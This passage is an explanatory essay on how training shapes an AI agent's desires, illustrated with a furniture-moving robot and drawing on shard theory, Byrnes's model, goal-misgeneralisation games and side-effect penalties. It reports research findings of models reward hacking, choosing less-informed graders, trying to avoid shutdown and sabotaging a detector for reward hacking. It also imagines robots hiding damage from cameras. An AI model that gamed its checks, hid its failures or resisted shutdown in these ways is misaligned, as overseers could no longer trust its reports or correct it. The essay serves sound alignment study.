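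Amir and colleagues suggest judging a goal by the groups it creates, because some properties of a grouping are useful whatever the agent wants. One such property is *telic-controllability*, which means the agent can get from its usual behaviour to any of the groups by a series of limited changes in how it acts. At the start of a chess game, a player can choose a move by aiming to control the centre of the board, but checkmate is too remote to guide the choice. When a group is out of reach, their algorithm creates an intermediate one on the way to it.

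This only partly avoids the regress. An agent indifferent to everything would have a single telic state and would already be in it, so it would pass the controllability test perfectly. The algorithm also needs a starting goal to revise. It could help someone who already wants her furniture undamaged settle on a manageable goal, such as getting the sofa as far as the landing without touching the wall, but it doesn't explain why she cares about the sofa.

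## How training gives goals to an artificial agent

An engineer can choose what to penalise in a household robot, but she can't directly choose what it will want. Suppose she lets it practise in a furnished flat, where a camera detects new scratches and software deducts a point for each one. The robot's future owner watches the camera feed and complains about the same scratches. A learning algorithm uses these deductions to adjust the robot's neural network, the mass of numerical connections that turns what it perceives into actions. After a few months, it hardly ever scratches anything. At least five desires would fit that record:

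- a desire for the furniture to be undamaged
- a desire to avoid the penalty
- a desire that no camera should see a scratch
- a desire for the owner's approval
- mere avoidance of the shapes it met in training, such as table legs and chair backs

After delivery, the robot has to move a wardrobe to clean behind it. Dragging the wardrobe is quicker than lifting it but will scratch the back panel, which faces the wall, so neither the owner nor a camera will see the damage. The penalty software is still running, and the robot also wants to finish quickly.

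| What the robot wants | What it does with the wardrobe | What would help reveal the desire |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged furniture | Lifts it | It also protects the table from sunlight, which the software never penalised |
| No penalty | Drags it, because no deduction will follow | It becomes careless once somebody disconnects the software |
| No scratch that a camera can see | Drags it and keeps the scratched side to the wall | It still hides scratches from cameras after the software has gone |
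| The owner's approval | Drags it, unless she is likely to find out | It becomes careless with an owner who doesn't mind scratches |
| Distance from familiar shapes | Drags it, because a flat panel resembles none of them | It steers around a cardboard cut-out of a table leg |

Only the first robot does what the engineer intended, and she could not have picked it out from the training record. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* argues more generally that AI systems that behave nearly identically in training can produce radically different results afterwards, depending on their motives. The behavioral selection model predicts a system's motives by identifying which ones would cause the behaviour that training strengthens. All five desires meet that criterion as long as they lead to the same behaviour.

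They may not do equally well if the cameras can't see every part of the practice flat. Suppose one job in a hundred offers a short cut that leaves a scratch no camera can see and saves time worth 0.2 points. Over 1,000 jobs, a robot that takes these short cuts earns 2 points more than one that wants the furniture undamaged, so training slightly favours the wrong desire. According to the same post, the model's most important omission is what happens when a system reflects on its own motives.

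### Why reward need not become the thing wanted

Alex Turner, an AI researcher, argued in 2022 that the textbook description of reinforcement learning as learning to maximise a reward confuses what the learning algorithm does with what the trained agent wants. That description makes a desire to avoid the penalty seem like the natural result of training. Turner was mainly discussing policy-gradient methods, in which reward determines how much the algorithm strengthens or weakens the computations that led to an action.

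In Turner's example, somebody presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The network is processing rubbish and bins at those moments, so the button strengthens those computations. The robot may later learn what the button does. That knowledge alone gives it no motive to press the button, because training has never strengthened any thoughts about pressing it. If the robot already wants rubbish in bins, it has a reason not to press the button, because doing so would train it to press the button instead of putting rubbish away.

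Turner counts an agent as a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward. The furniture robot would face this choice if it could either scratch the table while the software was off, or leave it unscratched and lose points anyway because of a faulty camera.

Training that selects the agents that earn the most reward does not necessarily select a desire for reward. Turner points out that evolution selected animals for passing on their genes without producing animals that care above all about doing so. Selection for reward also selects for anything that always accompanies it. If the goal is the only red object in every training level, an agent that wants red objects does just as well as one that wants reward. Some theorems show that certain algorithms must eventually find the behaviour with the highest reward,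 but they assume far more exploration than any real agent could survive. A household robot that tried every possible action, for example, would soon fall down the stairs.

*When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the pseudonymous writer Gwern disagrees with Turner and argues that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. Turner accepts that AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, would pursue reward, and he expects many ordinary agents to have a weak desire for it. In a 2026 talk, de Font Reaulx described two opposing demands on reward. It has to be simple enough to correspond to innate signals, but it is also supposed to be what the agent is trying to achieve. Turner's argument in effect drops the second demand.

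Language models weaken one part of Turner's case. In 2022 he reasoned that an agent would acquire other desires before it had any idea of reward, as children come to love their friends long before they hear of dopamine. But a language model learns to predict vast amounts of text, some of it about AI and reward, before reinforcement learning begins. It can therefore already have thoughts about reward that reinforcement learning could strengthen. Turner has acknowledged this and now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did, though he still doesn't expect it to arise spontaneously.

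He cites an experiment by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Researchers trained a model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious cheating, then gave it a chance to rewrite its own reward function. The model rewrote it in far fewer than 1% of about 33,000 trials. That fits his view, although a model might also leave the code alone because its other training discouraged tampering.

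Models do often cheat in a different way, by finding a solution that scores well but doesn't achieve the task's purpose. A coding model might write the expected test answers into its program instead of solving the problem. Researchers call this *specification gaming* or *reward hacking*. It doesn't establish that the model wants the score. Similarly, a robot that pulls a rug over a scratch might want to avoid a penalty, hide the scratch or keep its owner happy. Turner's argument shows that reward doesn't become the goal by definition, but experiments are needed to find out whether a particular system wants reward.

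### Shard theory

Turner and Quintin Pope also proposed that rewards instead create *shards*, which are influences on decisions that particular contexts activate. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, describes human values as shards. If someone tells a joke and her friend smiles, the smile triggers a reward in the joke teller's brain. The reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to tell a joke or to meet the friend at all. This creates a friendship shard that influences her in similar situations.

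In *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading*, Turner breaks a desire for sweets down into many small rules. One makes a person grab a sweet she can see. Another starts her planning how to get sweets when she is hungry, her blood sugar is low and the plan she is considering could include them. A third makes her mouth water at the word "candy". The robot's furniture shard might similarly contain rules for lifting chairs, fetching a mat when a hot pan comes near wood, and suggesting wider routes when it carries a sofa. If one rule were missing, the robot would be clumsier in some situations but would still care about furniture in the ordinary sense.

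In this theory, desires guide the search for plans rather than being scores for the search to maximise. Turner compares two children. One wants to work hard, while the other wants his mother to judge that he is working hard. The second child would be satisfied with a plan that merely fools her, and the more plans he considers, the more likely he is to find one. A robot that wants its owner's approval is like the second child. A robot that wants undamaged furniture has no reason to look for plans that only appear to protect the table, because it can predict that they would lead to more damage.

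Agents that understand their own shards can also plan around them. Turner imagines a man who is kind everywhere except in one holiday home, where he becomes abusive towards his wife. If he knows this about himself, his other values will lead him to stay away from the house and try to change.

A commenter on Turner's essay objects that capable people can act without the usual triggers. Suppose the hard-working child moves to a tropical island to live with a grandmother who bakes cakes and never disciplines him, and has to study from recorded lectures. He no longer has classmates and teachers to activate his diligence, but he can make hard work an explicit goal and plan how to avoid the new distractions. The commenter expects highly reflective agents to work out what each of their shards is for, turn those purposes into explicit goals and eventually merge the goals into one. Someone with separate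 desires not to kill, to cheer people up and to be a good friend might then become a utilitarian and abandon the original rules.

Another commenter replies that the child's existing shards must have produced the decision to adopt the goal. He also doubts that many people who start out with such values abandon them when they become philosophical adults. That seems true of people, but it is weaker evidence about artificial agents, which may be able to inspect and revise their desires much more thoroughly.

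*Shard theory*, an essay that compares shard theory with psychology and neuroscience, supports the theory's emphasis on context. It describes a 2016 experiment by Anderson and colleagues in which participants searched for coloured circles, some of which earned them money. Colours that had earned money in the past captured their attention, and the effect was stronger in people who released more dopamine. But the essay objects that shard theory leaves out deliberate control, as when someone on a diet reaches for juice, remembers the diet and takes water. It also questions the idea that far-sighted shards gain power over the others, because people wouldn't need diets if a desire to be healthy could reliably keep them out of sweet shops. People also learn most of the concepts in their long-term plans from others, which rewards for their own past behaviour don't easily explain.

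### Byrnes's model

Steven Byrnes's *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* describes an agent whose world model and value function are separate parts of its design, as he believes they roughly are in the brain. He compares this to an agent with desires and a "little demon" that edits them. At first the agent has no desires. If it later gives 10 points to a situation that brings a reward of −5, the demon lowers the score. The demon represents learning from prediction errors. It doesn't understand the world, so it follows simple rules, such as changing the value of whatever the agent is thinking about when the error occurs.

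Training attaches values to concepts in the agent's world model. If a robot loses a point while dragging a chair across the floor, the value of dragging may fall, but so may the value of chairs or floors. Further experience should correct some of these mistakes, because the robot will often be near chairs and floors without losing points.

The first concept that predicts a penalty well has a lasting advantage. Suppose a robot loses one point for every scratch and has learned to value a scratch at −1. Its predictions now match the penalties, so there is no error left to correct. If the robot then discovers the penalty software, the idea of a penalty predicts the same lost points, and training gives that idea no value of its own. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals *blocking*. When an agent pursues its reward signal directly, for example by tampering with it, researchers call this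 *wireheading*. Byrnes thinks an agent may well develop a weak desire to do this, but that it would compete with the agent's other desires, much as most people want to feel good but also care about other things.

In a variation he thinks is closer to the brain, the demon edits a set of forecasts, such as how much salt a plan will provide, and a simpler mechanism combines them into a value according to the body's current needs. This would explain why Robinson and Berridge's sodium-deprived rats approached the salt lever at once. Their forecast of salt was unchanged, but it now raised the lever's value. With the same arrangement, an engineer could make a robot more careful immediately by increasing the weight it gives to forecasts of damage.

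Byrnes and the shard theorists agree that reward can shape an agent's desires without becoming the main thing it wants. They differ on how those desires produce decisions. In Byrnes's model, the agent evaluates plans and always picks the most desirable one. Shards need not score anything, and several may influence different parts of a plan. Suppose the robot meets a glass piano for the first time. If its furniture desire consists of many context-dependent rules, it may lift the piano carefully because the piano has legs, yet still put a hot pan on the lid. If the robot instead values the concept of furniture, it should be careful in both cases once it recognises the piano as furniture. A real network could show either pattern, because a shard can also involve concepts and a value function can treat the same object differently in different contexts.

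Byrnes's distinction between beliefs and desires is clearest for the kind of AI he has in mind, which nobody has built yet. It is harder to apply to a language model, where beliefs and desires may be mixed in one network. His model also doesn't guarantee consistent desires. The demon edits values without seeing how all the concepts relate, so the agent can find a plan attractive when it thinks about it one way and unattractive when it thinks about it another way.

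### Updating desires too much or too little

*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* describes how each further correction by the demon brings the agent's desires closer to the reward function, including its mistakes. With enough training, the furniture robot could come to want the camera not to report scratches, and put a cloth over the lens. Byrnes gives the example of an AI that is rewarded for positive human feedback and kidnaps people's families to get it. But if the engineer stops the corrections too soon, the robot may keep a crude early desire, such as avoiding table legs. Byrnes describes specification gaming as the danger of updating desires in ways that make them worse, and goal misgeneralisation as the danger of failing to update them.

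Stopping training partway is a compromise that works only if the agent learns the intended desire before the unintended one. Byrnes suspects that an AI would learn not to get caught misleading people before it learned not to mislead them, because people get annoyed when they catch it. For the same reason, the robot might learn to avoid visible scratches first, and stopping early would then preserve the wrong desire.

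He thinks human compassion depends on a more selective pause in learning. People learn what hurts others when those others are present, but he believes this part of learning stops when they are absent. He imagines an all-powerful being who offers him a bubble tea to give his spouse if he presses a button that destroys a distant planet of happy aliens. Nobody would know, but he would refuse because the thought of the aliens suffering is unpleasant in itself.

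The engineer could try something similar with the robot. Suppose it values scratching at −1 and makes a scratch that no camera records. The reward is 0, so the prediction error is +1, and with a learning rate of 0.5 the value rises to −0.5. A second hidden scratch raises it to −0.25, and the robot learns that scratches in hidden places are harmless. If the engineer allows updates only after somebody has inspected the furniture, the value stays at −1. The robot then cannot learn from going unnoticed, although it can still learn from an inspector's mistakes.

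One commenter doubts that innate compassion explains as much as Byrnes suggests, because for most of history people lived alongside slaves and saw their suffering without objecting to slavery. The commenter thinks people learn much of their morality from their culture and only gradually come to feel it, which would make it easier for an AI trained on human writing to acquire something similar.

An agent may also try to keep its desires from changing. Byrnes has never smoked, because he doesn't want to start wanting cigarettes. A robot that understood its training could avoid situations that would alter its desires, which would please the engineer only if those desires were right.

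Even a good desire can cause trouble if it never changes, because the concepts it depends on may not fit new situations. For example, sanding an old table removes part of its surface but may make it look better and last longer. A person unsure whether this counts as damage can imagine the result and see how she feels about it. A robot with a fixed value attached to "undamaged" has to rely on its existing associations, which conflict in this case. Updating too little also makes the final desires depend on the order of training, but Byrnes considers the poor fit with new situations a more serious danger. He has no solution to the trade-off between updating too little and too much.

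### Coins, keys and cheese

The best-known early demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation come from simple video games. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, in which a character jumps over obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level. When the experimenters moved it elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels made this much less common. Trainers who anticipate that an agent could learn either of two goals can therefore change which one it learns by including a few cases that distinguish them.

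The same researchers trained another agent to open chests with keys. During training, there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. In the test, there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent still tended to gather keys it could not use. The agent resembles the tenant who keeps protecting a table after her deposit has been returned, though its attraction to keys could equally be a habit.

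A third agent searched mazes for cheese that was always near the top right corner during training. When the cheese was later placed elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the corner and sometimes to the cheese. In 2023, Ulisse Mini, Turner and colleagues found 11 channels, or groups of internal signals, in the agent's network that tracked where the cheese was. By changing these signals, they could partly control where the agent went, sometimes drawing it to a place with no cheese. This is better evidence for a cheese-related goal than behaviour alone, because it shows that the signals helped cause the agent's movements.

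The result fits shard theory well, since the agent had at least two goals whose influence depended on the layout of the maze. It doesn't settle the disagreement with Byrnes, whose model applies to agents that plan with separate world models and value functions. These game-playing networks were also tiny compared with current language models, and none of them had knowledge of human motives before training.

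### When narrow training changes wider motives

A language model can acquire much broader tendencies than its training examples seem to teach. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant supplying insecure code without warning the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the trained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave none. When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the model did not develop the same hostility, even though the code was identical.

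In 2025, Mia Taylor and colleagues found that the effects of training on reward hacking spread in a similar way. They trained several models on more than a thousand examples of harmless cheating in small tasks, such as filling a poem with the words the grading method counted. The models began cheating in new settings and tended to choose graders who knew less. One of them, GPT-4.1, also produced fantasies about becoming a dictator and tried to avoid being shut down.

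These experiments trained models to copy prepared answers. Later that year, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied cheating that arose during reinforcement learning. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic's own training where those methods worked. One method was to end a program early so that the tests appeared to have passed. Around the time the model learned to cheat, it began behaving badly in unrelated tests. When asked to help write a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the tool in 12% of attempts. As in the maze, context affected which motives showed. After ordinary safety training, the model appeared to behave well in conversations but still had problems when it acted as an agent on longer tasks.

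One explanation is that training changes the character the model presents. *The persona selection model*, Anthropic's account of why AI assistants behave in human-like ways, proposes that a model learns from human writing to portray many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. On this account, repeated cheating during training is evidence about the assistant's character. Someone who cheats at work may be untrustworthy in other ways, so the model becomes more likely to produce other behaviour typical of such a person.

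MacDiarmid and colleagues tested a remedy that fits this explanation. During training, they told the model that cheating was acceptable for these tasks. It still learned to cheat, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. Cheating with permission is weaker evidence of bad character, much as playing a bully on stage doesn't make someone a bully. This drop is hard to explain if the spread of misbehaviour depends only on which actions training rewards, because the model cheated with or without permission.

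The reverse can happen too. In another 2025 experiment, Ariana Azarbal, Turner and colleagues told a model to cheat on programming problems but kept only the answers in which it hadn't. They then trained the model on these honest answers, without the instruction to cheat, and it became more likely to cheat. In the reasoning that accompanied the answers, the model had still paid attention to ways of passing the tests, and training apparently strengthened that attention along with the honest solutions. Similarly, even if the furniture robot had never scratched anything during training, if it had constantly checked where the camera was pointing, training could have strengthened the checking as well.

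*From personas to intentions* calls for research that combines behaviour with evidence from inside models and with interventions that separate competing motives. OpenAI researchers did some of this in 2025 when they compared a model's internal activity before and after training on bad advice and insecure code. They found a pattern of activity associated with morally questionable characters. The model was hostile more often when they strengthened this pattern and less often when they weakened it. Training on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored its earlier behaviour. The hostility therefore seems to come more from a shift in the influence of characters the model had already learned from text than from a new desire.

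## How one desire shapes action in many tasks

A desire matters in practice because of what it leads the agent to do, whether it came from scolding, a grandmother's example or a training algorithm. Someone who wants to keep furniture undamaged rarely takes on a task for that reason. She moves a table because she needs the space, vacuums because the floor is dirty and hangs a picture because she likes it, but the desire changes how she does each job.

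### From standing desire to movement

In *Towards a formalization of the formation and practicalization of goals*, Wassel and Thomason describe three steps from a desire to an intention. An agent forms a provisional goal from a desire and a perceived opportunity, plans ways to achieve it, and evaluates whether any of those plans is worth committing to.

In their example, a traveller unpacks in a hotel and finds he has forgotten his toothpaste. He has a standing desire to brush his teeth at bedtime and knows he needs toothpaste to do it, so he now wants toothpaste. But he doesn't know where to buy any and has no time to find out. The failed plan leaves him with a further desire, to know where a drugstore is. When he happens to walk past one, he can complete the plan, so he goes in. In the same way, someone who has run out of felt pads for her chairs may stop at a hardware shop she never planned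 to visit.

Wassel and Thomason prefer a rule that makes charging desirable to a robot whenever its battery isn't full, with a priority that rises as the battery empties. They object to a simpler design, in which a desire becomes active only when some quantity crosses a threshold, because a robot programmed to recharge below 50% would ignore a nearby charger when its battery was at 90%, even if it had nothing else to do. A person with a free afternoon might also act on a low-priority desire, such as waxing a table that is already in good condition.

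Their logic doesn't explain why the traveller sees the missing toothpaste as a problem, since he goes through most days without thinking about toothpaste. They attribute this to memory and attention. To show how desire directs attention, Neil Sinhababu, in *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended* (2009), imagines a hungry person walking into a kitchen with a coconut cream pie on the table. She will notice the pie and not the grain of the wood, unless she has strong desires about wood grain.

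Knowledge has little effect on what people do while they aren't thinking about it. In *Précis of Humean Nature* (2018), Sinhababu gives the example of a person who knows that a bus goes to the station but won't board it unless this occurs to her in time. Similarly, a woman carrying a table through a narrow door may not think to wrap it in the blanket she knows is in the cupboard. Sinhababu thinks people avoid being overwhelmed by their many beliefs and desires by dealing only with those they can attend to at once, but that this often leads them to make poor decisions. So if the woman scratches the table, that is only weak evidence that she didn't care about it.

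The desire can also become active before anything goes wrong, perhaps when she merely pictures a corner of the table catching the door frame. Sinhababu distinguishes positive desires, which bring delight or disappointment, from aversions, which bring relief or anxiety. By this test, her desire is an aversion if she feels anxious as the table approaches the frame and relieved once it is through.

How clearly she pictures the damage matters too. Sinhababu holds that vivid images strengthen a desire's effects, an idea he takes from Hume. Hume discussed a story in which Themistocles told the Athenians he had a secret plan that would greatly benefit them. He explained it only to Aristides, who reported that it was advantageous but unjust, and the Athenians unanimously rejected it. The plan was to burn the ships of the other Greek states. Hume thought the vote was weaker evidence of their love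 of justice than it seemed, because "advantage" is too general an idea to picture. They might have voted differently if they had imagined the burning ships.

Sinhababu uses vividness to explain why people hesitate to step onto the glass floor of the Grand Canyon Skywalk, 2,000 feet above the ground, even though they know they are safe. He also explains willpower as turning attention away from a temptation or towards a goal. But the principle is hard to test. For example, someone who watches another person fall ill after eating a strange fruit has a vivid image of the fruit and wants it less. Sinhababu replies that the principle covers only the immediate effect of an image, which a new belief can outweigh. *Le rappresentazioni vivide e i loro effetti*, a sympathetic commentary on his book, questions what vividness is and what effects it has.

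Attention also helps people make plans. In Sinhababu's view, someone who intends to go to the library starts thinking about routes because her desire to be there draws her attention to whatever she associates with getting there. The woman with the table may similarly think of the garden door, the blanket and the strong neighbour.

### Minsky's difference engine

Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, thought it was no use defining a goal as something a person wants, because that leaves wanting unexplained. In *Intentions and Goals*, part of his book *The Emotion Machine*, he describes having an active goal as running a process with three features. It has an *aim*, which is a description of a future situation that it can compare with the present one. It has *resourcefulness*, meaning methods that may reduce the differences between the two. And it has *persistence*, meaning that it keeps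 applying those methods.

Minsky thought that no machine clearly had all three until 1957, when Allen Newell, Clifford Shaw and Herbert Simon developed a program called the General Problem Solver. He calls his simplified version of it a *difference engine*. It repeats these steps:

1. Compare the present situation with the one described in the aim, and list the differences.
2. Pick the most serious difference.
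3. Apply a method designed to reduce that type of difference.
4. If this makes things worse, go back and try another method.

Each difference between the current situation and the desired one becomes a subgoal. Minsky's example is Joan, who is in Boston and has to present a proposal in New York the next day. She is 200 miles away and hasn't finished her presentation. Flying would reduce the distance fastest, but it involves driving to the airport, parking and queuing for security. After reviewing these steps, she decides to take the four-hour train instead, because she can work on the way.

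A difference engine can't plan several steps ahead, so it can't accept a short-term loss for a larger gain later. Suppose such a robot is pushing a table into the next room and reaches a doorway that the table is too wide to go through upright. The robot needs to pull the table back a metre and tip it on its side. But pulling the table back moves it further from the next room, so the robot undoes the move and tries something else. Minsky thought Newell and Simon abandoned the project because of this limitation, and that abandoning it was a mistake.

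To protect the furniture, the machine has to compare its aim with the situation it predicts each plan will bring about, as well as with the present one. A baby that gets too cold can react afterward, by shivering until it is warm again. But a table matches the aim until something scratches it, and then persistence won't restore the original surface.

### Weighing three plans

Suppose that getting the table into the next room is worth 20 points to the woman, each minute of work costs 1, and a scratch costs 50 multiplied by *w*, the weight of her desire to keep the furniture undamaged. Her score for a plan is then

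score = 20 − minutes − (risk of a scratch × 50 × *w*).

She has thought of three plans. She could carry the table through the narrow door, take it round by the garden, or wrap it in a blanket before using the door. At *w* = 1, the unwrapped table scores 20 − 2 − (0.10 × 50) = 13.

| Plan | Minutes | Risk of a scratch | Score at *w* = 1 | Score at *w* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow door | 2 | 10% | 13 | 16 |
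| Garden | 6 | 1% | 13.5 | 13.8 |
| Wrap it first | 4 | 2% | 15 | 15.6 |

At *w* = 1 she wraps the table, and at *w* = 0.4 she goes straight through the door. She switches between these plans at *w* = 0.5. Above *w* = 4, she cares so much about scratches that she goes through the garden. Someone who sees her wrap the table can therefore infer only that *w* is between 0.5 and 4, and only if her estimates of time and risk match the tabulated ones.

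Suppose her desire is instead a constraint, so she refuses any plan with more than a 2% risk and otherwise considers only the time. She rules out carrying the table unwrapped, then wraps it because this is quicker than going through the garden. Here she acts like someone with a weight of 1. But if she had no blanket and the garden gate were locked, the person with the weight would carry the table through the door, for a score of 13, while the person with the constraint would leave it where it was. If they were in a hurry and each minute lowered the score by 3, the person with *w* = 1 would carry the table unwrapped, because that would score 9 and wrapping it would score 7. The person with the constraint would still wrap it.

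A constraint might itself come from strong desires. Sinhababu suggests that when a person knows her other desires will always defeat an option, it can seem as inaccessible as if a physical barrier blocked it, and she stops considering it. On this account, she doesn't need a separate rule against dragging an antique across gravel. Cases where two strong desires favour different plans are harder, and adding up points may not settle them.

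### Different tasks and new ideas

Suppose the same woman is now vacuuming, and going slowly around the table legs takes an extra minute but reduces the risk of a mark from 5% to 1%. At *w* = 1, the lower risk is worth 0.04 × 50 = 2 points, so she slows down. At *w* = 0.4, it is worth only 0.8, so she doesn't. When she hangs a picture above the sideboard, she lays a cloth over the sideboard in case she drops the hammer, and stands on a stool instead of the arm of the sofa. Someone who knew about the desire could have predicted her behaviour in all three tasks.

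What she does can also change while her desire stays the same. A friend points out that she could take the door off its hinges, which would take 3 minutes in all and leave a 1% risk. This plan scores 16.5 at *w* = 1 and 16.8 at *w* = 0.4, so it is the best option with either weight. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) give the example of a runner who wants to avoid injury and adds regular stretching to her routine when she learns that it helps. They regard this ability to combine a goal with new knowledge as perhaps the hallmark of goal-directed behaviour.

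The way an agent phrases a goal to itself can also affect its planning. Abel and Ho compare wanting to eat out less with wanting to cook at home more. Both goals lead to much the same behaviour, but the second is a better starting point for planning because it is easier to think of one dish to cook than of all the restaurants to avoid. Similarly, "keep something soft between the table and the wall" is easier to plan from than "don't damage the table".

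Some engineers want robots to have desires of this general kind. In *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots* (2024), Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues propose that a robot should represent what its user wants as a desire that doesn't depend on particular surroundings, then find goals that satisfy that desire wherever the robot is. A desire to have fruit sorted might mean bananas in a basket and pineapples in a case in one kitchen, and apples in a pot and pears on a plate in another. They also mention "do not break things" as such a purpose. They leave open how the robot should find the right goals in a new place. A household robot, for example, would have to work out that a piano stool counts as furniture and an empty cardboard box doesn't.

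### Combining goals

A runner who wants to run the Boston Marathon and avoid injury can combine the two goals into one. She still goes on practice runs but lengthens them only gradually. Abel and Ho show that combining the *behaviours* that serve two goals is much less reliable.

In one thought experiment, a rat faces a big yellow cheese, with a small blue cheese off to one side and a small pink one off to the other. If the rat wants the big cheese and one of the small ones, it should curve toward that small one on the way. Averaging the two curved paths gives a straight line to the big cheese that misses both small ones. If the rat instead combines the goals before it plans, it will find a route that collects all three.

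Suppose a lamp stands in the middle of a hall, and a robot has learned two safe routines, one that passes it on the left and one that passes it on the right. Averaging them sends the robot into the lamp. This matters for shard theory, in which several learned influences affect a decision together. The influences are more likely to produce sensible behaviour if they interact while the agent is still planning than if each one acts directly on its movements.

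### What a reward function can express

The numbers in the table-moving example mean nothing on their own. If we doubled them all, making the task worth 40 and subtracting 2 for each minute and 100 for a scratch, every choice would stay the same. Abel and Ho argue more generally that a reward of 7 has no meaning until it is connected to something else, and they propose connecting it to preferences between ways of behaving. Researchers can then ask which preferences a reward function can express.

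Most of reinforcement learning uses *Markov* rewards, which depend only on the present situation, not on how the agent got there. In 2021, Abel and colleagues examined whether such rewards can divide an agent's possible policies, or rules for choosing actions, into acceptable and unacceptable ones. A reward function does this if every acceptable policy has a higher expected total reward, with later rewards discounted, than every unacceptable one. They proved that for some ways of dividing the policies, no Markov reward function can do this.

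For example, suppose a robot puts cork or felt mats under the furniture in one room and then in another. In the second room, it can't see or remember what it used in the first. Its owner accepts either material as long as both rooms match. Let cork and felt earn *a* and *b* in the first room, and *c* and *d* in the second. The matching policies earn *a* + *c* and *b* + *d*, and the mixed ones earn *a* + *d* and *b* + *c*. Both pairs add up to *a* + *b* + *c* + *d*, so the two matching policies can't both score higher than the two mixed ones. The same is true if the second room's reward is discounted. If the robot could remember the first mat, the reward could depend on whether the second one matched it, and both matching policies could score higher.

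In 2023, Michael Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly when a Markov reward is enough, under certain assumptions about how preferences between policies relate to those between outcomes. The preferences must satisfy the four standard axioms of expected-utility theory, plus a fifth about how preferences carry over when outcomes come later. One of the standard axioms requires the agent to be able to compare any two options. Abel and Ho note that Ruth Chang and Robert Aumann questioned this requirement. A person doesn't meet it if she can't say whether a burn on her grandmother's table would be worse than a missed wedding.

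Abel and Ho also list other ways of representing goals, including constraints, strict orders of priority, and formulas that refer to what has happened over time. Many of these can express more than Markov rewards can. An engineer who wants a robot to keep the risk of a scratch below 2% may therefore do better to specify that limit directly than to look for a penalty that produces it.

Adding a reward for intermediate progress can accidentally change the goal. A runner who wants to finish the marathon in under four hours might motivate herself by trying to beat the previous day's time. If she attaches value to improving but none to getting slower, her best strategy is to get slower and improve over and over. Similarly, a robot that earned points for polishing out scratches, and lost none for making them, could earn more by scratching the table and polishing it again. Andrew Ng and colleagues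 showed in 1999 that rewards for progress leave the best behaviour unchanged only if moving backwards loses as much reward as moving forwards earns.

### Writing the desire into a machine

Designers can't list every object that a household robot should leave intact. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) describes a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida that ran over animal faeces and kept cleaning, smearing them around the house. The robot was doing what its owner wanted by cleaning the floor, but it had no representation of what else might go wrong.

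*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues, made the problem well known with the example of a robot that has to move a box across a room. If the robot gets a reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock over a vase in its way, even if going around would take only slightly longer. Amodei and colleagues observe that robots need to avoid knocking over furniture in a wide variety of tasks, including painting and cleaning. They suggest training the part of the system that avoids side effects separately from the task itself, so that engineers can transfer that part from one robot to another. It would be an engineered version of a desire that shapes action in many tasks. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of simple test environments, lists scratching the furniture among the things people expect a box-moving robot to avoid without being told.

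Most proposals subtract a penalty from the reward for the task. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues write it as

total reward = task reward − β × deviation from a baseline.

The baseline is a situation to compare with the present one, and β has the same role as the weight *w*. Krakovna and colleagues use the example of a robot that makes omelettes to explain why they prefer a weight to a constraint. A rule against irreversible changes would stop the robot from breaking eggs, however much anyone wanted an omelette. With a suitable β, the robot breaks the eggs, because the task requires it, but walks round a vase.

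Amodei and colleagues point out that if the baseline is the room as the robot found it, which is the obvious choice, the robot would also resist changes that it didn't cause. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with a conveyor-belt restaurant, where the robot takes a dish of sushi off the belt to stop a customer from eating it. In a living room, the robot might stop the owner from sanding her own table.

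Another baseline is how things would be if the robot had never done anything. This removes the robot's motive to interfere with the customer but gives it a motive to undo its own work. Suppose the robot earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt that would have carried it to destruction. In the baseline the vase breaks, so the intact vase counts as a deviation. The robot can collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt, which Krakovna and colleagues call *offsetting*. Doing nothing can also be hard to define. Amodei and colleagues point out that a robot that suddenly stops acting while carrying a heavy box isn't being passive.

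The *stepwise* baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The robot has no reason to undo its good work, but it could put a vase on the belt without a penalty, because the vase is still whole when the comparison is made. Krakovna and colleagues solve this by also comparing what would happen after each option, acting or doing nothing, if the robot did nothing from then on.

The designer must choose how to measure the deviation as well. One measure asks only whether the robot can get back to the baseline. It gives the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase and for breaking a hundred, so a robot that has broken one has nothing more to lose. *Relative reachability* instead counts how many situations the robot has put out of reach:

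penalty = average over all situations *s* of max(R(baseline, *s*) − R(now, *s*), 0).

R(*x*, *s*) is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how easily the robot can get from situation *x* to situation *s*. In the simplest version, it is the highest probability of ever getting there.

In a room with two vases, which the robot can break but never mend, there are four possible situations, depending on which vases are intact. At the start, the robot can reach all four. If it breaks one vase, it can still reach two of them, so the penalty is 0.5. If it breaks both, it can reach only one of them, and the penalty is 0.75. The penalty increases with the damage, but slowly. By the same calculation, the penalty for breaking a hundred vases is just under 1, less than twice the penalty for breaking one. The measure also weights all situations equally, so the penalty for scratching a packing crate could be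 as high as for scratching an heirloom.

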